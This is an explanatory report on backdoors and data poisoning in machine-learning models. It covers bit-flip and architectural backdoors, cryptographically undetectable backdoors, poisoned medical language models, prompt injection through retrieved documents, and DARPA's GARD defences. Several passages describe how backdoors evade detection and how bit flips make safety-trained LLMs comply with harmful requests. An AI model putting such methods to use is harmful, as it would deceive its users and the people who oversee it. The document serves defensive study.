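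Flipping one bit can be enough if it strengthens the link between a neuron whose output is usually near zero and the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose the neuron's output is 0.01 on ordinary pictures, and the flip doubles the link's weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The score for that answer then rises by only 0.0075 on those pictures. But if the attacker designs a trigger that raises the neuron's output to 20, the flip adds 15 to the score.

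Flipping that one bit in a real memory chip is much harder, so the number of flips is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty. *Deep TROJ* (2024) points out that the attacker needs to know the model's weights and where they are in memory. *ROBBIN* (2026) adds that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. If vulnerable cells are evenly spread, only about one 4-kilobyte block of memory in 2,000 has one at the required position. Each block would also have about 16 vulnerable cells, and an accidental flip in an exponent can ruin the model. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) dealt with some of these constraints and planted the first Rowhammer backdoor on actual hardware.

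Researchers have since extended the method to language models. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) cites an attack called PrisonBreak, which flipped several bits in a graphics processor's memory to make safety-trained language models comply with harmful requests. *BridgeHammer* (2026) covers chips whose main and graphics processors share memory.

### Backdoors in the architecture

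Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put the backdoor in the network's design instead of its weights. They added a path from the input to the output that responds to the trigger. Because the path is part of the design, it remains after the user retrains the network from scratch. An attacker could publish code for such a network and wait for others to reuse it.

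A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), concludes that cleaning the data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning won't remove these backdoors on their own. It also describes a variant that can leak or change other users' outputs by exploiting the way servers process several users' requests together. The customer in BadNets was safe from architectural backdoors because he specified the architecture himself. Someone who downloads a model together with its code has to read the code to check for them, which is harder when the network is large, complicated and designed by software.

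### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) exactly defined what makes a backdoor undetectable. Researchers had often used the word for backdoors that existing detectors missed. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

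Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ a model with the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$, which outputs 1 for "suspicious", satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The attacker can increase the security parameter $n$, for instance by using a longer key. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. If an efficient test flags 3% of honest models, it also flags almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones. Every efficient detector therefore has an ROC-AUC of practically 0.5.

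The definition has two main versions. In the weaker one, *black-box* undetectability, the test can only submit inputs to the model and look at the outputs. In the stronger one, *white-box* undetectability, it can also read all the weights.

### A backdoor with a signature for a key

The black-box result applies to any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version, in which the company divides the input's numbers into groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. A small extra circuit counts the non-negative numbers in each group. If all the counts match the secret choices, the circuit determines the output. Otherwise, the original model does. With 40 groups, an input has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching by accident, but someone who knows the choices can make any input match by changing the signs of at most 40 numbers. However, anyone who finds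 the circuit can read the choices and use the backdoor too.

A digital signature scheme removes this weakness. It uses a private key to sign any message and a public key to check whether a signature is valid. Someone who has only the public key can't feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones.

The company treats each loan application as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and some unimportant digits $\sigma$. The backdoored model is

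$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To get a loan approved, the company sets $y$ to the value for approval, signs $(w,y)$ with its private key and writes the signature into the unimportant digits. The model contains only the public key, so the bank could read every weight and still be unable to find an application on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree. The bank couldn't make a new fraudulent application even if it had caught a hundred of them.

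All of this assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the proof of undetectability covers only a bank that sends queries to the model. A bank that reads the weights might find the signature checker inside its loan model, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

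Their white-box results cover a much smaller class of models. The main one is for *random Fourier features*, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr).$$

The honest algorithm picks the vectors $g_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The dishonest company picks vectors that look equally random but have a hidden regularity. When it adds a secret vector to $x$, every $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ changes by a whole number plus roughly a half. This shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, ignoring full turns, so each cosine changes sign. The sum then changes sign too, which flips the decision.

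Finding this regularity in the weights is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers expect these problems to resist even quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer network with the more common ReLU neurons, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

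The company can follow the prescribed algorithm exactly, use the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. This backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both white-box undetectable and impossible to copy. They also call the construction a proof of concept, since developers normally train all of a network's layers, which might destroy a backdoor in the initial random weights.

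### What inspection can't do, and what is left

If these assumptions hold, no efficient method can take any model from an untrusted supplier and certify, from its outputs alone, that it has no backdoor. For some simple networks, reading the weights doesn't help either. But most attackers don't use these constructions, so a detector may still find their backdoors. IARPA's TrojAI programme set out to test whether detectors could do this.

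The bank could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, most obviously by training the model further. However, most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. This would protect the backdoor, but an owner who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

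Another option is to average the model's output over many slightly noisy copies of each input. A change to the input that is much smaller than the noise then has little effect on the result, even if somebody designed the model maliciously. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes.

The bank could instead demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. To rule out the random-features backdoor, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure they were truly random. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself. This approach also works only when the bank knows which algorithm it wants, not when it's paying for the company's expertise.

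An attacker who controls only labels can't build a backdoor of this strength. Kaneko (2026) gives a short proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker labels 1,000 examples according to a secret rule, and the model learns the rule in training. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of his own can run the same training and get a model that also follows the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was hard.

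The proof doesn't cover poisoning in which the attacker has optimised the training text itself, as in *Winter Soldier*. It also assumes the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers, when a real defender may not have seen even one. Kaneko's result is therefore limited to whether a defender can work out the rule from examples, and doesn't address whether he will notice the backdoor.

### Who has this kind of access?

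Insiders have the most direct access. An employee with write access to a company's model storage can replace a weights file, and one with access to the training system can interfere during training. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training.

Hosting platforms hold many customers' models. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz reported serious flaws in two of them. Its researchers uploaded to Hugging Face a model that ran their code when the platform loaded it, and from there they could reach systems shared with other customers. On SAP AI Core, they started as an ordinary customer running a training job and obtained administrator rights over the cluster. They could also modify software that SAP distributed internally. Both companies fixed the flaws. Wiz did not show that anyone had altered a customer's model.

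Anyone who redistributes an open-weight model can alter its weights without breaking into a system. Many people download a version that a stranger has compressed, converted to another format or fine-tuned. Compression and fine-tuning can legitimately change almost every weight, so a comparison with the original will show many differences even if none is malicious.

### Hashes and signatures on weights

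Cryptographic hashes, which some image datasets use, can also reveal changes to a weights file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the publisher posts the hash, users can compare it with the hash of their own copy. But an intruder who replaces the weights on a website can often replace the hash on the same page too.

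Signatures solve this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key kept away from the website, and users check the signature with the public key. The intruder can replace the file but can't produce a valid signature for the new one. The signature should also cover the code that defines the architecture, because an attacker could otherwise add a backdoor there without changing the weights.

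A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't show how the file was made. If 250 poisoned documents got into the training data, or an insider edited the weights the day before the release, the publisher's signature will still be valid. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed PoisonGPT with their own key, and the check would have helped only users who noticed that the key didn't belong to EleutherAI. A compressed version of a model also needs a new signature from whoever compressed it, so its users have to trust that person as well as the original developer.

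Users normally check a model's signature before they load it, so the check can't protect against bits that flip in memory afterwards. To protect against those flips, the operator needs error-correcting memory or regular checks of the weights while the model runs.

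## What would it take to steer a high-stakes decision?

To steer a high-stakes decision, an attacker has to know which data or weights matter, reach them, and get his change past data cleaning and later retraining. The model then has to pass its acceptance tests and receive the right input, and a person or an automatic system has to act on the output. Researchers have shown that some of these steps are feasible in medicine, lending and malware detection, but their experiments stop at the model's output and did not change a real patient's treatment or a real loan.

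### The whole chain

Let $p_1$ be the chance that the first step works, and let each later $p_i$ be the chance that step $i$ works once the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole attack works is then

$$P=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6.$$

An attack that needs six steps, each with a 70% chance of success, works about 12% of the time. If five of the steps have a 90% chance and the sixth has a 5% chance, it works about 3% of the time, so a defender can gain a lot by making a single step very hard.

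An attacker can attempt some steps repeatedly. Once a backdoored fraud filter is in use, for example, a gang can keep sending it payments. If each payment has a 20% chance of getting through and paying off, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker who wants to change a single decision, such as who gets a particular donated kidney.

Making one step easier can also make another harder. A rarer trigger, for example, makes the model more likely to pass its tests, but it is harder for the attacker to get into an input at the right moment.

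Nobody has measured how well different attackers manage each step. A rough assessment looks like this:

| Step | Patient state | Insider | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what matters | Can build a stand-in model and experiment | Often knows the system already | Has to guess, or probe a product anyone can buy |
| Reach it | Through suppliers, public data or a recruited employee | Easy within the job, hard outside it | Through public data and files or payments that anyone can submit |
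| Survive cleaning and retraining | Can rehearse against likely defences | May know the checks | Mostly trial and error |
| Pass acceptance tests | Can rehearse, but may not know the private tests | May know the tests or help to run them | Feasible if the change is narrow |
| Get the right input in | Hard inside a closed organisation | Often easy | Easy where the group supplies the input |
| Get someone to act | Hard to control from outside | Can sometimes approve the result himself | Easy where the system acts automatically |

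In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider ordinary insiders the most realistic attackers in medicine. Radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts add records as part of their jobs, even though they have no access to the model's code. Suppose 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 images to a shared training set, and a technician at one hospital plants 250 poisoned ones. Those images make up 0.025% of the pooled data but about 1.25% of that hospital's contribution, so the hospital has a much better chance of finding them than whoever trains the model.

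Outsiders might also get data into a model's training set. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people $100 to $400 each, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total, to visit doctors over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that writes up consultations puts their stories into the medical records, and a later model trains on those records. The attack is hypothetical and has no precedent, and the researchers rate their confidence in it as low. Their estimates that many attacks would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months or longer are also expert judgement.

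A state can attack a supplier instead. No single organisation can realistically vet all the public datasets and ready-made models it relies on, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme. Poisoning one supplier reaches many customers at once, but the attacker has little control over how each customer retrains the model or uses its answers.

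### Why an accuracy test misses a narrow change

Suppose a hospital's model normally makes errors on 5% of cases, and poisoning raises this to 5.1%. The hospital tests the model on $n$ random cases. Chance alone makes the measured error rate vary, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true error rate. A common rule is to take a rise seriously only if it exceeds two standard errors. For a rise of 0.1 percentage points to be that large, the hospital needs

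$$n=\frac{4\times0.05\times0.95}{0.001^2}=190{,}000$$

test cases. Even then it would miss the change about half the time, because the measured rise is as likely to fall below 0.1 points as above it. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the clean error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a separate test of the same size, each test needs about 380,000 cases.

Running a clean model and the suspect model on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because only the ones where the models disagree matter. If they disagree on 2% of cases, a test of about 80,000 cases is enough. But the hospital needs a model it knows is clean.

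A test needs far fewer patients if it includes only those the attack affects. Suppose the attack affects only people who take a certain pair of drugs, 0.2% of all patients, and raises their error rate from 5% to 55%. The overall error rate still rises by only 0.1 percentage points. But in a test on 100 of these patients, a clean model would make about 5 errors and the poisoned one about 55. Even 20 of them would probably be enough to tell the two models apart.

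The large random test would contain the same evidence. About 380 of its 190,000 cases would be patients on this pair of drugs, and the model would get about 209 of them wrong instead of 19. The hospital would only have to break its results down by drug combination to see it. If it checked 1,000 subgroups with the two-standard-error rule, about 23 would raise false alarms, but a stricter threshold would remove most of those and still catch a 50-point jump in the error rate.

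Subgroup tests work only when the hospital's own records contain the affected cases. They miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because no existing patient record contains the phrase and every subgroup looks normal.

### Warfarin doses and interest rates

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. One of their models predicted a patient's weekly dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from personal details, gene variants and other medicines. They used 1,400 records from each of their datasets and trained on a third of those records. The attack added invented patients and adjusted their features and doses step by step to make the model's errors as large as possible.

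When invented patients made up 20% of the training data, half of the predicted doses changed by at least 139% and a tenth by at least 359%. When they made up 8%, half of the doses changed by at least 75%. These figures are for LASSO, a common form of regression that keeps the weights small. The paper's text describes some of the changes as averages, but its table lists percentiles, so they are minimums for each group.

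Errors this large make the attack easy to notice. A patient whose normal dose was 30 mg a week would get about 72 mg. Three quarters of all doses would be wrong by 93% or more, and a pharmacist would probably question the first few prescriptions. Doctors also test warfarin patients' blood regularly and adjust the dose to the result. Jagielski and colleagues studied only availability attacks, which break a model, and left attacks on chosen patients to later work, so their experiment doesn't show how to steer a dosing model.

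An attacker may not need the real training data. When the researchers designed the poison on substitute data, the warfarin models' squared errors were 9% and 30% higher than with poison designed on the real data. A cruder attack needed only the averages and correlations of the data and permission to query the model.

A second model predicted the interest rates of loans on Lending Club, a website where people lend to each other. With 20% poison, its typical error was about 19% of the gap between the lowest and highest rates, compared with 16% under an older attack. The researchers found this model harder to damage than the others, perhaps because a straight-line formula fitted the loans badly even without poison. They didn't work out which borrowers would have paid more, or whether a lender would have noticed.

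Their defence, TRIM, fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until nothing changes. In most of their experiments, this brought the error back to within 1% of the clean model's. Older methods did much worse. In one case, a standard robust regression more than tripled the error the attack had caused.

TRIM also comes with a guarantee. Let $\alpha$ be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. If TRIM finds the best possible solution, which it may not, then for ordinary regression the average squared error on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the clean records is at most

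$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

times the clean model's average error on all of them. For $\alpha=20\%$ this is 1.25 times the clean error, on at least 80% of the records. The guarantee says nothing about the other 20%, which leaves plenty of room for an attack on a few chosen patients.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger applied a new attack to another medical problem, without assuming inside knowledge of the model. They also tested a defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it worked well.

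### Medical advice from language models

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, tested much smaller poisoning rates. They used a language model to write false medical articles and added them to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the lead researchers' institution, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data made harmful answers significantly more likely, and standard medical benchmarks couldn't detect the poisoned models. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%.

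The experiment shows what might happen to a model trained on similar text. NYU Langone describes the targets as popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but GPT-4 can't literally have been a target, since outsiders can't change its original training data.

Alber and colleagues also built a check on the model's answers. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a *knowledge graph*, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags claims that the graph doesn't support. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its flags were correct. This defence is promising because it doesn't depend on how the model came to be wrong or whether a trigger was involved. As with detectors for poisoned models, though, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. The check would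 also miss advice that is true in general but wrong for the particular patient.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, came closer to clinical decisions. They fine-tuned several language models on answers to real hospital notes, using either sensible answers or harmful ones, and then asked for advice about other patients:

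| Model | Recommended a vaccine, clean | Recommended a vaccine, poisoned | Suggested a dangerous drug combination, clean | Suggested a dangerous drug combination, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

The attacker in this experiment had a great deal of control. The poisoned models were apparently fine-tuned only on harmful examples, and the effect weakened as the share of those examples fell. No doctor or patient received the models' advice.

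In two of the nine comparisons Yang and colleagues made between clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o, the poisoned version scored lower by more than three standard errors: 69.9% against 73.6% on one medical benchmark for the vaccine attack, and 61.2% against 67.7% on another for the drug attack. They nonetheless describe the scores on the three benchmarks they used as similar. A hospital with a clean version for comparison would have had reason to investigate. A narrower attack would be harder to detect this way. The standard errors on one of these benchmarks, MedQA, were about 1.1 points, so a change of 0.1 points would be indistinguishable from noise.

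Abtahi and colleagues conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough whatever the size of the dataset. Yang and colleagues needed a large number, but for a different kind of attack. They changed the advice given to patients in general, whereas the backdoor in the 250-document study had a rare trigger to shield it from clean data. Much of the support for the figure of 100 to 500 also comes from general image and text benchmarks, which are weak evidence about a hospital's own system.

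An attacker with access to a model's weights does not need to poison the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

There may be easier ways than poisoning to make a model give bad medical advice. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 malicious instructions without changing its training, and it recommended vaccines to 4.0% of patients and dangerous drug combinations to 80.6%, about the same as after poisoned fine-tuning. Many clinical tools also look up documents before answering, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection through those documents as often more pressing than poisoning. *Learning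 When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a benchmark for false information in looked-up passages, such as outdated guidelines. The paper calls this "knowledge poisoning", although the model's weights stay the same.

### Malware scanners

The chain is shorter for malware scanners. According to *PBP* (2024), recent research assumes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker submits harmless programs that contain an odd pattern, then later adds the same pattern to his malware. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) and *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) are examples of this research.

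The attacker supplies both the training files and the file he wants the scanner to let through, so he can easily provide the input the attack needs. He also doesn't have to persuade anyone, because a scanner normally lets a file it labels "harmless" through automatically. If each of the remaining four steps has a 70% chance of success, he would succeed 24% of the time instead of 12%.

Some attacks hide only one family of malware. If that family makes up 0.2% of a scanner company's test files, the company has the same problem as the hospital with its drug combination and should test each family separately. *PBP* also points out that researchers haven't tested retraining defences enough at low poisoning rates, which are more practical for attackers. A wrong label in an experiment doesn't show that an attacker could break in, because an organisation may have other defences that watch what a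 program does once it runs.

### A soldier with a patch

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, gives a hypothetical military example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). A model classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues, and an attacker could train it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA doesn't say that this has happened or been tested on a real system.

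Many soldiers wear patches, so a backdoor triggered by any patch would cause obvious errors in testing. The attacker would do better with one unusual design that his own troops could wear for a particular operation. His troops would then control when the trigger appeared, which would complete the fifth step. He would still have to get doctored images or weights into the other side's system, possibly years earlier, and hope that nobody replaced the model before he needed it.

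Strom (2021) ran poisoning experiments with military uses in mind for *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps' staff college. The experiments used simulated clusters of points and simple classifiers, so they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could fool a targeting system.

### What a human reviewer adds

The soldier example also shows a common weakness in human review. If the model labels a soldier a civilian, it raises no alert, so an analyst who checks only alerts never sees the mistake. A missed tumour or a wrongly approved payment raises no alert either. If staff check every alert and 1% of everything else, they will see only about one in a hundred of the cases that a backdoor lets through.

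When a person sees the output, the result depends on how much they rely on it. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model alone was 90% accurate, yet the physicians who used it did no better than the others, which might suggest they would also ignore bad advice. However, Artsi and colleagues also report that physicians who saw the model's suggestions tended to settle on shorter lists of possible diagnoses, which they take as a warning about over-reliance. The model wasn't poisoned, so the trial doesn't show how often physicians would catch deliberately harmful advice.

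Reviewers do better with a source the attacker hasn't tampered with. In another study Artsi and colleagues describe, established drug-interaction software found 280 clinically relevant interactions in real patients' medication lists, while GPT-4 found 80. A pharmacist using such software could catch many dangerous combinations whatever the language model recommended. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing a model with its own earlier versions and with other suppliers' models, and sending disagreements to a clinician. They acknowledge that nobody has validated this in a hospital.

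An attacker willing to wait could also keep each error small. If the right dose of warfarin were 30 mg a week, a pharmacist would question 72 mg but probably not 33 mg. The hospital would have to look at many patients together to find a change that small. In Jagielski and colleagues' data, the middle 80% of weekly doses ran from 15.5 to 52.5 mg, which suggests a standard deviation of about 14 mg. The average over 1,000 patients then has a standard error of about 0.5 mg, so a 3 mg increase in everyone's dose would stand out. If the attacker raised the dose only for patients with one gene variant, the hospital would have to average those patients' doses separately.

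## What did DARPA's GARD programme do about poisoning?

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) dealt mainly with altered inputs to finished models, and its research teams could choose whether to work on poisoning. They built a public testbed with five poisoning scenarios. The programme also helped fund a defence with a mathematical guarantee, which works on small image datasets but scales badly. In 2024 DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. DARPA's newer programme, SABER, attacks military vehicles and drones to find out how vulnerable they are.

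### An optional subject

*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA's call for research proposals, set out a 48-month programme in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Several teams would develop theory and defences, and one would build the framework for testing them. No organisation could do both, because DARPA wanted objective tests.

DARPA defined GARD's focus as attacks that "induce incorrect behavior in ML systems by manipulating their inputs". It listed dataset poisoning among the attacks to consider, but let each team choose whether to spend the four-year programme defending against poisoning, attacks on a finished model, or both. DARPA encouraged but did not require teams to address backdoors planted through training data, and it planned to add backdoors to the tests in the second phase.

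DARPA also required teams to use published attacks rather than invent new ones. This made tests easier to compare, but left the defences untested against unpublished attacks. DARPA excluded military systems and data because it regarded GARD as basic research. It also excluded the general cybersecurity of machine learning systems, which would probably cover an intruder who replaces a weights file. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began around the same time, looked for backdoors in finished models.

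Some press accounts gave poisoning a much larger role. In January 2019, Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* also described "inference attacks" as a way to find out what data a model was trained on. DARPA's February solicitation used the term for attacks at inference time, when a finished model handles a new input, and excluded work on data theft and privacy. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing*, from April 2020, described GARD's goal as preventing the contamination of training databases. Its main example was a piece of black tape that made a Tesla's software read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, which is evasion rather than poisoning. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced the programme, used a similar example of an altered stop sign.

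### What counted as success

DARPA's two main metrics compare four accuracies. Let $N$ be the model's accuracy with no attack and no defence, $P$ its accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new one. Then

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

The "defense figure of merit" is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The "defense improvement over baseline defense" is the accuracy the new defence restores divided by the accuracy the existing defence restores. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 30%, and a new one brings it back to 70%. The new defence scores 60/80, or 0.75, on the first metric and 60/20, or 3, on the second.

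For images, DARPA wanted scores on the two metrics above 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third. The defence in the example would pass the second phase but not the third, which would require an accuracy above 86%. For sound and video, the final target for the second metric was over 100. A defence can hardly do better than restore all the lost accuracy, so it could reach 100 only if the existing defence restored 1% of it or less.

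Targeted attacks and backdoors barely affect overall accuracy, so these metrics suit them only if the evaluator calculates the accuracies on targeted or triggered inputs. If overall accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.9%, a random change of 0.05 percentage points moves the first metric by 0.5. If a backdoor cuts accuracy on triggered inputs from 90% to 5%, a defence must bring it back to about 86% to score 0.95.

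DARPA set no separate targets for poisoning, but its additional metrics included the number of poisoned examples an attack needs and the resources needed to run a defence. Its suggested baseline was the "Madry defence", which trains a model on altered inputs to protect it against evasion.

A government evaluator would design the test scenarios, including at least one in the physical world in each phase. DARPA told teams to expect datasets at least as large as ImageNet, which has over a million images.

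### The testbed and the toolbox

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that GARD researchers had released four resources:

- Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defences under repeatable conditions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defences.
- APRICOT, a dataset of over 1,000 photographs containing printed patches meant to fool object detectors.
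- A self-study course from Google Research, with deliberately flawed defences for researchers to practise on.

Only the first two have much to do with poisoning. IBM had built ART before GARD began, and GARD "made it better", Bruce Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Draper managed the programme after Hava Siegelmann. In *How to secure AI systems*, a podcast interview from the Open Source Initiative, he said ART was for people who build AI systems and Armory for people who test them. GARD had about 15 partners, and most of the work took place at universities.

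Armory's *Scenarios* page describes ten scenarios in which the attacker alters inputs to a finished model, and five in which the attacker poisons the training data. One poisoning scenario uses the BadNets method, with a visible trigger and wrong labels. Two others plant backdoors with correctly labelled images. A fourth, Witches' Brew, needs no trigger and makes the model misclassify a few chosen images. The fifth makes an object detector mislabel objects, miss them, or report objects that aren't there. The listed datasets include sets of German traffic signs, small photographs and short speech recordings, all far smaller than ImageNet.

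In the backdoor scenarios, Armory reports the attack success rate and three accuracies: on all clean test data, on clean data from the class under attack, and on all the test data after the trigger has been added to that class. A strong backdoor produces high values on all four measures. For comparison, Armory includes a "perfect" filter, which is given the identities of the poisoned examples, and a random filter. A useful defence should perform between the two.

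Filters can also remove good data, especially unusual examples. GARD researchers therefore devised a bias metric, described in Armory's *Poisoning* guide. Armory splits each class into typical and unusual examples and compares how often the filter removes each kind. If a filter removes 20% of unusual stop-sign pictures but 5% of typical ones, the difference is 15 percentage points. A car trained on few pictures of snow-covered signs might fail to recognise one, even if the filter had removed all the poison.

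Anyone comparing results from Armory has to check how each scenario defines the poisoning rate. In the BadNets scenario it is the share of one class that is poisoned, and in Witches' Brew it is the share of the whole dataset. If a dataset has ten equally large classes, a setting of 10% poisons 1% of the data in BadNets and 10% in Witches' Brew.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) showed why common tests were needed. It repeated four published attacks and then varied the conditions. Feature collision, from *Poison Frogs!*, succeeded 92% of the time under conditions like the original ones, but 51% of the time under more ordinary training with randomly flipped and cropped images. Another attack's success rate fell from 88% to 19%. In the paper's standard test for networks trained from scratch, feature collision succeeded in about 1% of attempts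 and Witches' Brew in 26%. The paper also found that the same poisoning rate can give very different success rates on datasets of different sizes.

Armory's documentation links most of its scenarios to results for standard attacks and defences. These results are useful for comparison, but they don't show whether GARD's own teams met DARPA's targets. Neither the 2021 announcement nor DARPA's *GARD* programme page gives a score on either of the two main metrics.

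### Poisoning research with GARD money

Some of the programme's work on poisoning appeared in academic papers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, acknowledges GARD's support for several contributors. It concludes that the field lacked controlled comparisons, which Armory was meant to provide.

*Sleeper Agent* (2021) also acknowledges GARD, although it introduces a new attack. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images so that a network trained on them from scratch responds to a trigger. None of the poisoned images shows the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, because he can prepare the images with a stand-in network.

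This seems to conflict with the rule against new attacks, but DARPA had reserved the right to change a team's work if there were too few published attacks. The attack also had other funders, including the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, so GARD may have paid for a different part of the work. Armory later included Sleeper Agent as one of its five poisoning scenarios.

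### Deep Partition Aggregation

The clearest defensive result came from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which cites GARD's solicitation number in its acknowledgements. Its certified defence splits the training data into $k$ non-overlapping parts and trains a separate model on each, so a poisoned example can corrupt only one model. The defence then returns the answer that gets the most votes from the models.

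The split must not let one example affect where the others go, so Levine and Feizi calculate each example's part from the example itself. If they assigned examples in order instead, inserting one near the start would shift all the later ones into different parts. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder. They also sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so that the same part always produces the same model.

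Suppose 250 models classify a road sign, with 180 voting for "stop", 50 for "speed limit" and 20 for other labels. Inserting or removing one training example changes only one part of the training data, and therefore at most one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead of 130 by two. An attacker therefore needs at least 65 insertions or removals to erase the lead. That could be enough to change the answer if ties go to "speed limit", but if they go to "stop", the attacker needs at least 66.

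In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. No attack can change the answer if its total number of insertions and removals is at most

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\bigl(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

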